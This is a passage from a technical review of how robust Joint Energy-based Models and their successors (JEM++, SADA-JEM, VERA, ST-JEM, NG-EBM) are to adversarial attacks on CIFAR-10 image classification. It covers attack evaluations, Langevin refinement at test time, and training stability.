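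The paper shows the results of these attacks only as curves, so any exact figure for JEM-0 is an estimate read from a plot. For L∞, Croce and Hein give robust accuracy as 50.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 19.8% at 8/255. Their decimals are spurious, since 19.8% of 300 images would be 59.4 images. The plot is only precise enough to give about 51% and 20%.

Croce and Hein did not report a value from the L2 curve. The nearest figure at a budget of 0.5 comes from Augustin and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack on a pretrained JEM-0 and measured about 40.5% robust accuracy. The 2019 curve is probably somewhat higher at that point, because AutoAttack is a stronger attack.

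JEM-0 was far less robust than adversarially trained networks. Croce and Hein list an L∞ network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with 87.1% clean accuracy and a reported 47.0% under attack at 8/255. JEM-0 was almost six points more accurate on clean images but about 27 points less accurate at that budget. For L2, they list a public network with 90.8% clean accuracy and a reported 70.1% at a budget of 0.5. These reported figures come from different attacks and samples than JEM-0's, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

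Yang and Ji found the same ranking in 2021, when they ran Foolbox's PGD in both norms and again published only curves. JEM and their faster version, JEM++, were about equally robust, more so than a standard classifier but less so than an adversarially trained one. They thought the adversarially trained classifier led because it was trained on the same PGD attack that they used for testing. Since they used the same tool as the earlier evaluation, their result supports the ranking more than the accuracy values on the curves.

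### Sampling error and other limits

With only 300 images, chance alone can move a result by several points. For a robust accuracy p, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 300)

The margin of error is 5.5 percentage points either way at p = 40% and 4.5 at p = 20%. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would reduce the margin at 40% to about one point.

Using the same images for every model makes comparisons more precise than these margins suggest. Suppose one classifier withstands the attack on 120 of the 300 images and another on 138, a difference of six percentage points. On two independent samples, the margin would be about 7.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On shared images, the margin depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. If only the second is right on 24 images and only the first is right on 6, the margin shrinks to about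 3.5 points and the difference is probably real. Readers can't make this calculation for the published curves without results for individual images, so small gaps between the curves remain hard to interpret.

JEM-0's lead over the standard classifier at L∞ 8/255 is much too large to be chance. Standard networks keep almost no robust accuracy at that perturbation size, so JEM-0's 20% means it correctly classified about 60 images that the standard classifier almost always got wrong.

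Sampling error can raise or lower measured robust accuracy, but a weak attack can only raise it, and testing more images does not correct this. AutoAttack, which did not exist in 2019, later reduced JEM-0's robust accuracy at 8/255 to 6.4%, a drop of more than 13 points. That is about three times the sampling margin, so the choice of images is very unlikely to explain it. The 2019 curves are evidence that JEM-0 was harder to attack than a standard classifier, but weaker evidence of how often it withstands a determined attacker.

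The margin also leaves out variation in robustness between training runs, which Grathwohl and colleagues did not report. They attacked one JEM network in both norms. Their models regularly diverged during training, and they had to restart them from saved checkpoints, sometimes with a lower learning rate or more SGLD steps. Two networks whose training differed in these ways may not be equally robust, even if they reach the same clean accuracy.

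The results also do not show whether the gain carries over to other data or architectures. Grathwohl and colleagues also trained JEM on SVHN and CIFAR-100, reaching 96.7% and 72.2% clean accuracy, but reported attacks only on CIFAR-10. All their JEM networks were WideResNets, whereas the L2 comparison model was a different kind of ResNet, so that comparison mixes the effects of training and architecture.

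### Images grown from noise

Classifiers often give confident labels to meaningless images, and Grathwohl and colleagues tested for this weakness too. Following Schott and colleagues, they started from noise and altered it to raise the probability of the label "car", stopping when that probability exceeded 0.9. They did not limit the size of the change. They called the results distal adversarials because these images need not be close to any photograph.

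For the standard classifier, the final images still looked like unstructured noise. The L2 adversarially trained network produced images that had some structure but were not realistic. JEM's images had visible car parts and looked somewhat like natural photographs. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images".

The test was too narrow to support that conclusion, since it covered one label and relied on looking at a few pictures. The search also resembled JEM's own training, in which SGLD repeatedly turned noise into more probable images. Starting from noise and following gradients was therefore likely to lead towards the kind of image JEM had learned to generate, and could miss meaningless images that JEM labels with confidence.

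Such images seem to be common, judging by Grathwohl and colleagues' own test of telling CIFAR-10 photographs from outside images. When the outside images were uniform noise and the score was confidence in the top label, the standard classifier reached 0.97 and JEM reached 0.41. Random guessing gives 0.5, so JEM was usually more confident about the noise than about the photographs. When the score was log p(x), JEM separated the two perfectly, but its label probabilities do not take that density into account.

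Augustin and colleagues tested the claim directly and could not confirm it. On uniform noise, JEM-0's confidence scored 0.118 by the same measure, compared with 0.95 for their standard network. They then changed each noise image by up to 1.0 in L2 distance to maximize the classifier's confidence. JEM-0's score fell to 0.025 and the standard network's to 0.094, so neither was reliable under attack.

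They did find some support for the car pictures. When they altered photographs to raise JEM-0's confidence in a chosen class, features of that class appeared, though with many artefacts. Raising JEM's confidence in a class can evidently produce recognisable features of it, but JEM can also be confident when no such features are present.

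## Attacks on the classifier with Langevin refinement

JEM-0 was weaker than adversarial training even in the original tests, so the claim that JEM could compete with adversarial training rests on JEM-1 and JEM-10, the versions with Langevin refinement. Refinement makes a classifier harder to attack whether or not the classifier becomes more robust, so these results depend heavily on how the attacker handled refinement.

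### The refinement procedure

Refinement runs the sampler from JEM's training on the test image, with the same settings. Each of the k steps is

x_new = x + ∇LogSumExp f(x) + 0.01 z

where z is standard Gaussian noise. The softmax then classifies the final image. Grathwohl and colleagues hoped, in line with the density argument, that these steps would undo an attack. The step uses no label, because at test time nobody knows the right one. It also has no distance limit, so refinement may move an image further than the attacker did.

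On clean images the cost is small. Croce and Hein measured 92.8% accuracy for JEM-0, 92.3% for JEM-1 and 91.0% for JEM-10.

### IGEBM and its re-test

Du and Mordatch had tried refinement earlier in 2019 on a model that later papers call IGEBM, which computes a separate energy for each label and picks the label with the lowest energy. Du and Mordatch report that it classified only 49.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and Grathwohl and colleagues list 49.1%.

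Du and Mordatch attacked IGEBM with 20 steps of PGD, using the negative energies as logits and without accounting for refinement. The defence then refined the attacked image with ten Langevin steps under each label's energy, keeping every colour value within 0.03 of its starting value, or about 7.7 brightness levels out of 255. They reported that IGEBM beat an adversarially trained network at L∞ budgets above 13 levels.

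They had also tried PGD with gradients through the sampling steps, and found it less successful. That should have raised a doubt, because an attacker who can differentiate the whole defence knows everything that one who cannot knows. The worse result suggests that the gradients were poor.

Grathwohl and colleagues objected that the attacker in the published test had no gradients through the refinement, and they attacked IGEBM again using those gradients. They gave IGEBM ten refinement steps and compared it with JEM. The table shows the perturbation limits, in brightness levels, above which IGEBM was more robust than JEM.

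| Norm | Usual budget | IGEBM ahead of JEM | IGEBM ahead of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8 | above 12 | above 18 |
| L2 | 127.5 | above 525 | above 280 |

Every crossover lies well beyond the usual perturbation budget. IGEBM has a clean accuracy of 49%, so it can overtake a rival only once the rival has fallen below 49%. It therefore led only where all the models got most images wrong. Grathwohl and colleagues still took the result as a sign that the robustness of energy-based models deserved more work.

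Refinement can explain little of IGEBM's performance at large budgets. If an attack moves a colour value by 13 levels and refinement can move it back by at most 7.7, more than 5 levels of the attack remain. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, also object that this limit preserves part of the attack however many steps the sampler takes. They ran PGD on IGEBM at L∞ 8/255 and measured 32.2% robust accuracy without refinement and 36.7% with ten steps, so most of the robustness came from the network itself. Spectral normalisation, which Du and Mordatch had applied to every layer, may be part of the reason, because it limits how sharply the output can respond to the input.

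### The original attacks on JEM-1 and JEM-10

For JEM-1 and JEM-10, Grathwohl and colleagues used the same protocol as for JEM-0 but differentiated through the refinement steps when running PGD. This is harder than attacking an ordinary network because each refinement step already contains a gradient of the network, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, and for JEM-10 the attacker has to chain ten such steps.

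To deal with the added noise, Grathwohl and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), attacking this average over several runs:

log p_n^k(y|x) = (1/n) Σ_i log p(y|x_i), with each x_i drawn from SGLD(x, k)

SGLD(x, k) means k refinement steps starting from x, and n is the number of independent runs, or draws. The averaged values serve as the classifier's logits. Because the formula averages log-probabilities, a single bad draw can lower the result sharply. If one draw gives the true label a probability of 0.81 and another gives it 0.01, the result corresponds to 0.09, whereas averaging the probabilities would give 0.41.

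The attacks used five draws of the Langevin noise. On JEM-1, ten draws gave almost the same curve as five. Ten were too slow to run on JEM-10, so the paper assumes that five are also enough there, where the noise passes through nine more gradient steps.

The paper again presents its results as curves. Croce and Hein read them as showing that robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255 rose from about 20% for JEM-0 to 42% for JEM-1 and 48% for JEM-10. The first refinement step added 22 of those 28 points. At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 51% to 67% and 73%. JEM-10 was effectively tied with the 47% reported for adversarial training at 8/255, because the sampling margin with 300 test images is almost six points either way. It kept higher accuracy on clean images.

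Grathwohl and colleagues expected longer chains to be even more robust, but attacking them would have taken too much compute. PGD with 40 iterations, 20 restarts, five draws per iteration and ten refinement steps per draw needs 40,000 refinement steps to test one image at one perturbation budget, unless an attack succeeds early. The binary search then repeats this at several budgets.

They ran two checks for misleading gradients. In the first, more refinement steps also made the classifier more robust to the gradient-free boundary and pointwise attacks. Both attacks did worse than PGD, so the gradients through the sampler carried some information. But the boundary attack ends close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein later excluded one of their own attacks, FAB, from their tests of other randomised defences for this reason. PGD's advantage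 over the boundary attack is therefore weak evidence that it came close to the best possible attack.

In the other check, a transfer test, Grathwohl and colleagues made L∞ adversarial examples for JEM-0 and gave them to JEM-1 and JEM-10, which classified many of them correctly. They concluded that refinement can correct adversarial perturbations. However, their attack searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled JEM-0, so JEM-0 only just misclassified the examples. They also counted an image as safe at every budget if refinement corrected its one example. Suppose PGD fools JEM-0 by changing an image by 3 levels, and JEM-10 classifies the result correctly. The image would then count as robust at 8 levels too, although nobody tried a larger perturbation of it.

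### What a refinement step does to an attacked image

The formula for the refinement step helps explain why barely misclassified examples are the easiest to repair. Differentiating the log-sum-exp gives

∇LogSumExp f(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ∇f(x)[y]

The step is an average of the directions that raise each logit, weighted by the classifier's class probabilities. If an attack has raised the probability of a wrong class to 95%, the direction that raises that class's logit gets a weight of 0.95. The other nine classes, including the true one, share the remaining 0.05. The step therefore mostly raises the logit that the attack has already raised.

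This does not make repair impossible, because raising one logit can also raise another. Let w be the wrong label and t the true one, with logit gradients g_w and g_t, and suppose that the remaining 5% belongs entirely to t. For a small step, the wrong label's lead f(x)[w] − f(x)[t] changes in proportion to

(g_w − g_t) · (0.95 g_w + 0.05 g_t) = 0.95‖g_w‖² − 0.05‖g_t‖² − 0.90 g_w·g_t

The step helps only if this is negative. If the two gradients have equal length, it is never negative. If they are perpendicular, g_t has to be more than 4.4 times as long as g_w. The true logit must therefore be much more sensitive to the image than the wrong logit, and a successful attack gives no reason to expect that.

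At the decision boundary, both probabilities are 0.5 and the expression becomes ½(‖g_w‖² − ‖g_t‖²), so the wrong logit's lead shrinks whenever the true logit's gradient is even slightly larger. Refinement should therefore correct a fair share of the examples that have only just crossed the boundary, but far fewer of those an attacker has pushed deep into the wrong class. It can also push correctly classified images near the boundary into the wrong class, which is consistent with the small loss of clean accuracy. Because JEM's steps are not small and the network's gradients change during refinement, this calculation predicts a tendency, not the outcome for any particular image.

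JEM's noise is about 141 times smaller than Langevin sampling requires, so it is probably too small to wash out the attack as a proper sampler's noise would. *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI* (Crum, Sunny and colleagues, 2023) gives the inverse temperature as twice the gradient multiplier divided by the noise variance. A correct sampler for p(x) has an inverse temperature of 1. JEM's settings give 2 / 0.0001 = 20,000, so in the limit of small steps the procedure would sample from a distribution proportional to p(x) raised to the power of 20,000. That distribution is so concentrated on the most probable images that refinement is close to plain gradient ascent.

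The noise is also tiny compared with the attack along the direction of the adversarial perturbation, which is the direction that matters. Over ten steps, the noise added in any fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 0.03. On JEM's pixel scale, the usual L2 budget is 1.0, and an L∞ attack that moves every colour value by 8 levels has an L2 norm of about 3.5. The noise by itself can undo only a few per cent of either perturbation.

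Refinement is nearly deterministic, so five draws were probably enough even for JEM-10. If the original attack was too weak, the more likely causes are the chain of second derivatives and the limits of fixed-step PGD.

### Later attacks on refined JEM

Two independent teams attacked refined JEM in 2020, and both found far less robustness than claimed. Croce and Hein judged that JEM's randomness had little influence, so they ran AutoAttack on JEM-0 and reused the adversarial examples on JEM-1 and JEM-10. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set and averaged the results over five runs.

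| Robust accuracy, L∞ | JEM-0 | JEM-1 | JEM-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, original attack | 51% | 67% | 73% |
| 4/255, Croce and Hein | 42.6% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| 8/255, original attack | 20% | 42% | 48% |
| 8/255, Croce and Hein | 6.4% | 8.2% | 9.9% |

Robustness still rose with the number of steps, but at 8/255 ten steps added 3.6 points instead of 28. Nearly all of these examples still fooled the classifier after refinement, even though they were made without taking it into account. The original transfer test had suggested the opposite. The difference fits the calculation above, because Croce and Hein's most successful attack keeps raising the loss within a fixed budget, while the original attack looked for the smallest change that caused a misclassification.

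Hill and colleagues got a similar result by running ordinary PGD on the classifier, again ignoring the refinement. At L∞ 8/255, JEM kept 9.3% robust accuracy without refinement and 12.6% with ten refinement steps. They noted that this attack was much more effective than the original one, even though the original should in theory have benefited from using gradients through the sampler. They suspected that the second derivatives had obscured those gradients.

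Comparing the drops supports their suspicion. Under Hill and colleagues' attack, JEM-0 fell about 11 points from its original figure and JEM-10 about 35; under Croce and Hein's, they fell about 13 and 38. The drop for JEM-0 shows how much the original PGD fell short on an ordinary network. The extra 24 points or so for JEM-10 must come from how the original attack handled refinement, since both re-tests achieved this larger drop by leaving refinement out of the attack.

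The re-tests also reversed the comparison with IGEBM at 8/255, the usual L∞ budget. Hill and colleagues measured robustness of 36.7% for IGEBM and 12.6% for JEM-10, whereas the original comparison had put JEM ahead at budgets up to 12/255. JEM's earlier lead at 8/255 apparently resulted from the attack used.

Hill and colleagues also tried the longer chains that Grathwohl and colleagues lacked the resources to attack. These chains improved robustness, as Grathwohl and colleagues had predicted. With 1,500 steps, JEM's robust accuracy rose to 23.8% on 1,000 images, but its clean accuracy fell 17 points to 75.5%. The robust accuracy was measured against an attacker who did not take the longer chains into account.

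No independent team appears to have attacked refined JEM with a method designed for the refinement. Hill and colleagues had such a method but did not apply it to JEM, saying that sampling from so large a network took an extreme amount of computation and that an attack requiring less had already succeeded. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) used their method to test JEM and a successor, but its description of the tests mentions no refinement steps. The figures of about 10% and 13% for JEM-10 at 8/255 are therefore upper bounds that a dedicated attack could lower.

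### Why RobustBench excludes such defences

JEM-0 meets the entry rules of the RobustBench leaderboard, but JEM-1 and JEM-10 break two of them, because refinement is random and runs an optimisation loop on each input. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences with either feature often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

Randomness complicates the definition of robust accuracy as well as the attack. Suppose a classifier labels an attacked image correctly in nine runs out of ten. A tester who runs it once will probably count the image as robust, but an attacker allowed repeated tries will soon succeed. Researchers have handled this differently. Grathwohl and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over five draws, Croce and Hein averaged accuracy over five runs, and Hill and colleagues averaged logits over 150 draws before assigning the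 label. Randomness also makes gradient estimates noisier and misleads black-box searches, problems that EOT often, but not always, overcomes.

An optimisation loop makes computing gradients through the defence very difficult or extremely computationally intensive. Attackers usually need a loss function designed by hand for each such defence, and this process cannot be standardised. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may bias the leaderboard and that randomness can be useful, for instance in proving robustness. They preferred reliable figures to accepting every kind of defence, and promised to relax the rules if a dependable standard test appeared.

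### Long chains and other test-time defences

Hill and colleagues' own defence refines images with a sampler closer to a true Langevin sampler than JEM's. They trained a small energy-based model on unlabelled images and placed it in front of an ordinary classifier, training neither adversarially. Each test image went through 1,500 Langevin steps with noise in the correct proportion to the gradient. The defence had 84.1% clean accuracy and 54.9% robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255, compared with 45.8% robust accuracy for standard adversarial training. Up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, which casts further doubt on JEM's ten. Long chains also needed special training, which began with the Adam optimiser and then switched to plain stochastic gradient descent, to keep images realistic over many steps. JEM's images became oversaturated. The attack on this defence combined EOT with an approximation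 called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker refines the image, computes the loss gradient at the refined image, and applies it to the original as though refinement had changed nothing. Hill and colleagues attribute part of their success to the sampler being chaotic, which means this gradient carries little information. The attack could therefore fail even when adversarial examples exist, so 54.9% may be too high. Crum and colleagues later adopted the same design and found that it resisted attacks better when they used more Langevin steps to train the energy-based model.

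Defences that adapt to each test image have mostly done badly under closer examination. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them and found lower robust accuracy than reported every time, by more than half in four cases. Five of the nine started from a classifier that was already robust, and the added defence weakened four of these classifiers and left the other unchanged. This last defence, which resembles JEM's refinement, adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already prefers. That cannot change the decision except through numerical error. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 79.2%, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels reduced it to 66.6%, the same as for the classifier alone. JEM's refinement can change the label, though it too gives most weight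 to the label the classifier prefers.

Croce and colleagues tested a defence that, like Hill and colleagues', refines images with an energy-based model before passing them to an ordinary classifier. They did not attack Hill and colleagues' defence or JEM. The defence's original evaluation used BPDA and EOT and found 69.7% robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255. But the refinement could be differentiated directly, so BPDA's approximation was unnecessary. When Croce and colleagues used exact gradients averaged over 200 draws, ten attack steps reduced robust accuracy to 33.7%. The classifier alone had 0%, so the refinement offered some protection against the attacks tried, but it required 176 times the computation per image.

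## Training changes and their effect on stability, accuracy and robustness

Langevin refinement added only a few points to JEM's robust accuracy once attacks improved, so a larger gain would have to come from training. But researchers revised JEM's training mostly to stop runs from collapsing and to bring accuracy up to that of ordinary classifiers. They tested robustness, if at all, on the finished model.

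### Why training diverges

JEM's generative loss is the energy of real images minus the energy of samples, and it has no lower limit. A network can keep reducing it by raising the energy of samples that already look nothing like a photograph. Grathwohl and colleagues describe a stable region where real and generated images have energies in the same range, so the network has to learn something to tell them apart. Whether training stays in that region depends on the sampler. A correct sampler would almost never return an image of unusually high energy, since 20 extra units of energy make an image nearly 500 million times less probable, but JEM's short sampling chains can return such images.

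The trouble tends to start in the replay buffer. Now and then a run draws a stored sample with far more energy than the rest, more even than fresh noise. That sample's gradient can be orders of magnitude larger than the others in the batch, and the model diverges. High energy alone can't explain so large a gradient, because

∂E(x)/∂θ = −Σ_y p(y|x) ∂f(x)[y]/∂θ

is just a weighted average of the logits' gradients with the sign reversed, and the weights add up to one at any energy. The logits must therefore be extremely sensitive to the network's weights at that particular image. Yang and Ji observed a likely reason: when runs diverged, the sampler was producing images with extreme pixel values. Extreme inputs tend to produce large activations, which in turn produce large weight gradients, and JEM has no batch normalisation to rescale them.

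Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping gradients, clipping energies and skipping samples with atypical energies, but found no version that stabilised training without hurting classification or image generation. Lowering the learning rate and taking more SGLD steps consistently helped, but both slowed learning. When training diverged, they usually went back to a saved checkpoint and restarted with a different random seed. This worked less well late in training, so they raised the number of SGLD steps from 20 to 40. Even runs without the buffer, which took 80 steps from fresh noise, eventually diverged.

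The buffer also distorted what the model learned. On CIFAR-10, chains that had run for a short time almost always showed frogs, and old chains almost always showed cars. So a sample's class depended on its age, which should not happen if the buffer holds fair draws from p(x).

Other teams had similar trouble training JEM. Yang and Ji found that the official code regularly diverged before epoch 60 of 150. Piland, Sweet and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Generative Energy Based Models*, report that only around half of their JEM runs finished; in the others, the sampler's output grew without bound. Training a JEM network took them 85 hours, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary classifier. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-based Models and Their Practical Applications*, could not train the original JEM, so they compared their method with its published figures.

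Even a successful run was less accurate than a standard network, reaching 92.9% on CIFAR-10 compared with 95.8%. Most of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, so a form of joint training that kept batch normalisation could recover most of the lost accuracy.

### JEM++

Yang and Ji's JEM++ (2021) keeps JEM's objective but changes how it generates samples. To limit extreme pixel values, JEM++ clamps every component of the image gradient to between −1 and 1 before each step. With Yang and Ji's step size, each step then changes a colour value by at most 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels, plus a little noise. The original JEM adds the raw gradient, so a component of 50 would move a colour value by 50 units on a scale only 2 units wide.

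Another change makes the moves cheaper. An image affects the network only through the first layer, f₀, so the chain rule gives

∂E/∂x = s · ∂f₀(x)/∂x

where s is the gradient of the energy with respect to the first layer's output. Computing s takes a full forward and backward pass through the network, whereas the remaining factor involves one layer. JEM++ computes s once, holds it fixed for N moves of the image, and then computes it again, M times in all. Yang and Ji adapted this from YOPO ("you only propagate once"), a method for speeding up adversarial training. With M = 10 and N = 5, the image moves 50 times for the price of about ten full passes, while JEM makes 20 passes for 20 moves. The saving comes with some error, because s goes out of date as the image moves.

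In JEM++, Yang and Ji also start each new chain from a sample of a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of one class's training images. These samples are blurry, but much closer to photographs than uniform noise is.

These starting points make batch normalisation usable. It assumes that everything in a batch comes from a similar distribution, and a batch that mixes noise with photographs badly violates that assumption. Grathwohl and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that they later trained joint models with batch normalisation, but gave no details. Batch normalisation also let Yang and Ji replace the Adam optimiser, which JEM had to run at a learning rate of 0.0001 or below, with plain stochastic gradient descent at a rate of 0.1.

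The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. All the JEM++ versions use N = 5.

| Model | Clean accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| JEM, 20 SGLD steps | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| JEM++, M = 5 | 91.1% | 37.9 |
| JEM++, M = 10 | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++, M = 20 | 94.1% | 38.0 |
| M = 10, without clamping | 92.9% | 36.0 |
| M = 10, with Adam | 92.5% | 42.7 |
| M = 10, Gaussian starts, no batch normalisation | 91.1% | 39.8 |
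| M = 10, noise starts, no batch normalisation | 88.6% (diverged at epoch 28) | 35.1 |

A version with noise starts and batch normalisation neither classified well nor produced realistic images, so Yang and Ji give no figures for it.

The run that reached 88.6% started from noise and collapsed less than a fifth of the way through training, so the figure mostly reflects an unfinished network rather than the effect of starting from noise. It is better evidence about stability, since the run with Gaussian starts and no batch normalisation reached 91.1%. Adding batch normalisation while keeping Adam raised accuracy to 92.5%, and switching the optimiser raised it to 93.5%. Most of JEM++'s gain over its stripped-down version therefore came from standard classifier techniques that could not be used with the original sampler. Clamping added 0.6 points, barely more than the sampling margin of about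 half a point on 10,000 test images, and the FID was slightly better without it.

The most accurate JEM++ setting (M = 20) was slightly slower to train than JEM, and the fastest (M = 5) was less accurate. On Yang and Ji's hardware, JEM took 30.1 minutes per epoch and JEM++ took 12.5 minutes at M = 5, 20.1 at M = 10 and 32.5 at M = 20. Over 150 epochs, that is about 75 hours for JEM and 50 for JEM++ at M = 10. Raising N from 5 to 20 at M = 10 added only 0.3 minutes per epoch, which confirms that the full passes account for nearly all the training time.

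JEM++ did not diverge at M = 20, and Yang and Ji describe both M = 10 and M = 5 as highly stable. However, *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, a later paper by Yang, Ji and a colleague, lists M = 5 among the settings that can easily diverge in early epochs. The sampler in JEM++, which needs less compute, made divergence less likely but did not remove its cause.

### SADA-JEM

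That later paper introduced SADA-JEM, which keeps JEM++'s Gaussian starts and batch normalisation but returns to ordinary gradient steps and removes the sampling noise. It also uses a different optimiser and changes how the training images are treated.

The optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

min over θ of [ max over v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) ]

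Each update first moves the weights a distance ρ = 0.2 in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and then applies that gradient to the original weights. This doubles the computation for a weight update, but sampling still takes far more. The formula resembles that of adversarial training, except that the perturbation v is added to the weights instead of the image. The paper's plots of a "smoother energy landscape" also concern the weights: they show how the total energy of a set of training images changes as the weights change. Robustness depends on how the network responds when the image changes, and flatness with respect to the weights does not guarantee flatness with respect to the image.

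The other addition concerns data augmentation, the routine practice of flipping, shifting and cropping training images to add variety. JEM used augmented images for both terms of its objective, so it learned the density of cropped and padded images, and its samples showed cropping and padding artifacts. SADA-JEM uses augmented images for the classification term and the original images for the likelihood term.

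With 5, 10 and 20 SGLD steps per iteration, SADA-JEM reached 95.5%, 96.0% and 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly matching an ordinary classifier's 96.2%. This comparison slightly favours SADA-JEM, which uses SAM, because the same classifier reached 97.2% with SAM. On CIFAR-100 the gap remained wide, with SADA-JEM reaching at most 77.3%, against 81.3% for the ordinary classifier without SAM and 83.4% with it. Image quality improved far more than accuracy, with an FID of 9.4 at 5 steps, about a quarter of JEM's 38.4. Training was also very stable at 20 steps, where JEM regularly diverged.

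In the ablation, run with ten sampling steps, removing augmentation from the likelihood term improved image quality far more than adding SAM. It cut JEM++'s FID from 37.1 to 12.9, while SAM alone cut it only to 36.6. The accuracy gain is harder to attribute to either change. SAM alone raised accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1% and the augmentation change alone raised it to 93.6%, but both together raised it to 96.0%, more than three times the sum of the separate gains. Part of the difference may come from the learning-rate schedule. The paper reports that only the full combination was stable enough for a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually instead of in jumps, and that this schedule gave much better accuracy and FID. Greater stability would then have raised accuracy indirectly, by making the better schedule usable.

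### Replacing, discounting or dropping the samples

Other researchers concluded that SGLD itself was the problem. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, replaced it with a second network, a generator that turns random numbers directly into images. Their method, VERA, rests on an exact rewriting of the troublesome constant Z:

log Z = max over q of [ (average of −E(x) over images x from q) + H(q) ]

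Here q is any distribution over images and H(q) is its entropy, which measures how spread out q is. The maximum occurs when q equals the model's p(x). Training therefore pushes the generator towards low-energy images while keeping its output varied, and the joint model uses those images in place of SGLD samples.

In a comparison with VERA, JEM needed several restarts and four times as many sampling steps to complete 200 epochs. VERA never diverged, trained 2.8 times faster, and did not need the Gaussian noise that JEM adds to training images for stability. VERA's accuracy depended heavily on the relative weights of the classification and likelihood terms in its objective. With the classification term weighted 100 times as heavily, it reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 with an FID of 30.5. With equal weights, its FID improved to 27.5 but its accuracy fell to 76.1%.

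VERA doesn't model likelihood faithfully on photographs either. With the entropy term at full strength, the generator could produce only noise, so Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues cut the term's weight to 0.0001. This makes the generator's target p(x) raised to the power of 10,000, about as distorted as the power of 20,000 implied by JEM's settings. VERA also scored 0.33 at detecting celebrity faces as out-of-distribution images, which is worse than guessing, while JEM scored 0.75. This result led the researchers to ask whether SGLD training has benefits that are lost with a generator. JEM's robustness therefore may not carry over to VERA.

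Liu and Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, did without generated images entirely. They trained on log p(y|x) and log p(x|y) together and approximated the second term by comparing each image with other training images:

log p(x|y) ≈ log [ exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_i exp(f(x_i)[y]) ]

The sum runs over 65,536 stored network outputs for earlier training images x_i and approximates an integral over every possible image. Liu and Abbeel call this approximation crude. All the x_i are real photographs, so the loss directly constrains the energy only at such images. This makes training stable and accurate. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for standard training. Without batch normalisation, the figures were 94.6% and 93.6%. However, the method generates poor images, and Liu and Abbeel had to restore JEM's own likelihood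 term, including SGLD, to produce good ones.

Sustek and colleagues kept SGLD but limited the damage from bad samples. JEM counts every sample equally. Their method, ST-JEM, puts the samples in one batch with the real images and, for an image with label y, gives each member of the batch the weight

w_i = exp(f(x_i)[y]) / Σ_j exp(f(x_j)[y])

If a batch holds one real image with a logit of 5 for its label and one failed sample with a logit of −5, the sample's weight is about 0.00005 and the real image's is about 0.99995. The real image's weight almost cancels the push to lower its energy, so the generative update nearly vanishes and the network trains as an ordinary classifier until the sampler recovers. When samples are good, the weighting biases training because the most probable samples count for more than they would under maximum likelihood.

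ST-JEM did not diverge. It reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% on CIFAR-100, against 93.5% and 72.0% for Sustek and colleagues' own ordinary classifier. Without generated samples, the same method reached 94.2% and 76.7%. On CIFAR-100, raising the number of samples per batch from 2 to 32 lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 74.3%. Sustek and colleagues concluded that the accuracy gain came from the form of the loss, not from learning to generate images. Without samples, their method closely resembles Liu and Abbeel's, which had also improved accuracy.

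Piland and colleagues went furthest by removing the likelihood term. They noticed that JEM's energy gradients at training images were small, so they trained a classifier with an extra term that favours a small ‖∂E(x)/∂x‖ at those images. This term is close to the first half of the score-matching objective, but their method omits the second half, which shapes the density. The method, NG-EBM (non-generative energy-based model), took 15 hours to train per model, compared with 85 for JEM, and it uses no sampler that could fail during training.

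### Whether robustness changed

Four of these six methods came with an adversarial test. Every one was a form of PGD on CIFAR-10 in both L∞ and L2.

| Method | Attack | Robustness compared with JEM |
|---|---|---|
| JEM++ | PGD from Foolbox | Similar |
| SADA-JEM | PGD, with Hill and colleagues' attacks for energy-based models | Similar, but higher with few SGLD steps |
| Contrastive hybrid training | White-box PGD | Comparable |
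| NG-EBM | PGD from Foolbox | Similar |
| VERA | None | Unknown |
| ST-JEM | None | Unknown |

In all four tests, JEM and the new method were more robust than a standard classifier. All four papers present the results as curves, so "similar" describes how close two lines look on a plot. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps* claims in its abstract that SADA-JEM is notably more robust than JEM, but its results section supports this only for models trained with few sampling steps.

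Robustness did not improve as much as the other measures. Between JEM and SADA-JEM, accuracy on clean images rose by about three points and the FID fell by about three quarters, while the PGD curves stayed close together. If unstable training or a poor model of images had been the main limit on JEM's robustness, fixing both should have visibly improved it.

The ablations hardly measured robustness, so they can't show how each training change affected it. Yang and Ji's ablation covers only accuracy and image quality, as do SADA-JEM's ablation and its comparison of ten optimiser settings. Both methods changed several things at once, so a gain in robustness from one change could have cancelled a loss from another. Batch normalisation is an obvious candidate for closer study, since JEM's robustness results come from a network without it and JEM++'s from a network with it. Liu and Abbeel say that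 weighting their two terms equally gave the best robustness and accuracy, but they publish no robustness figures for the other weightings.

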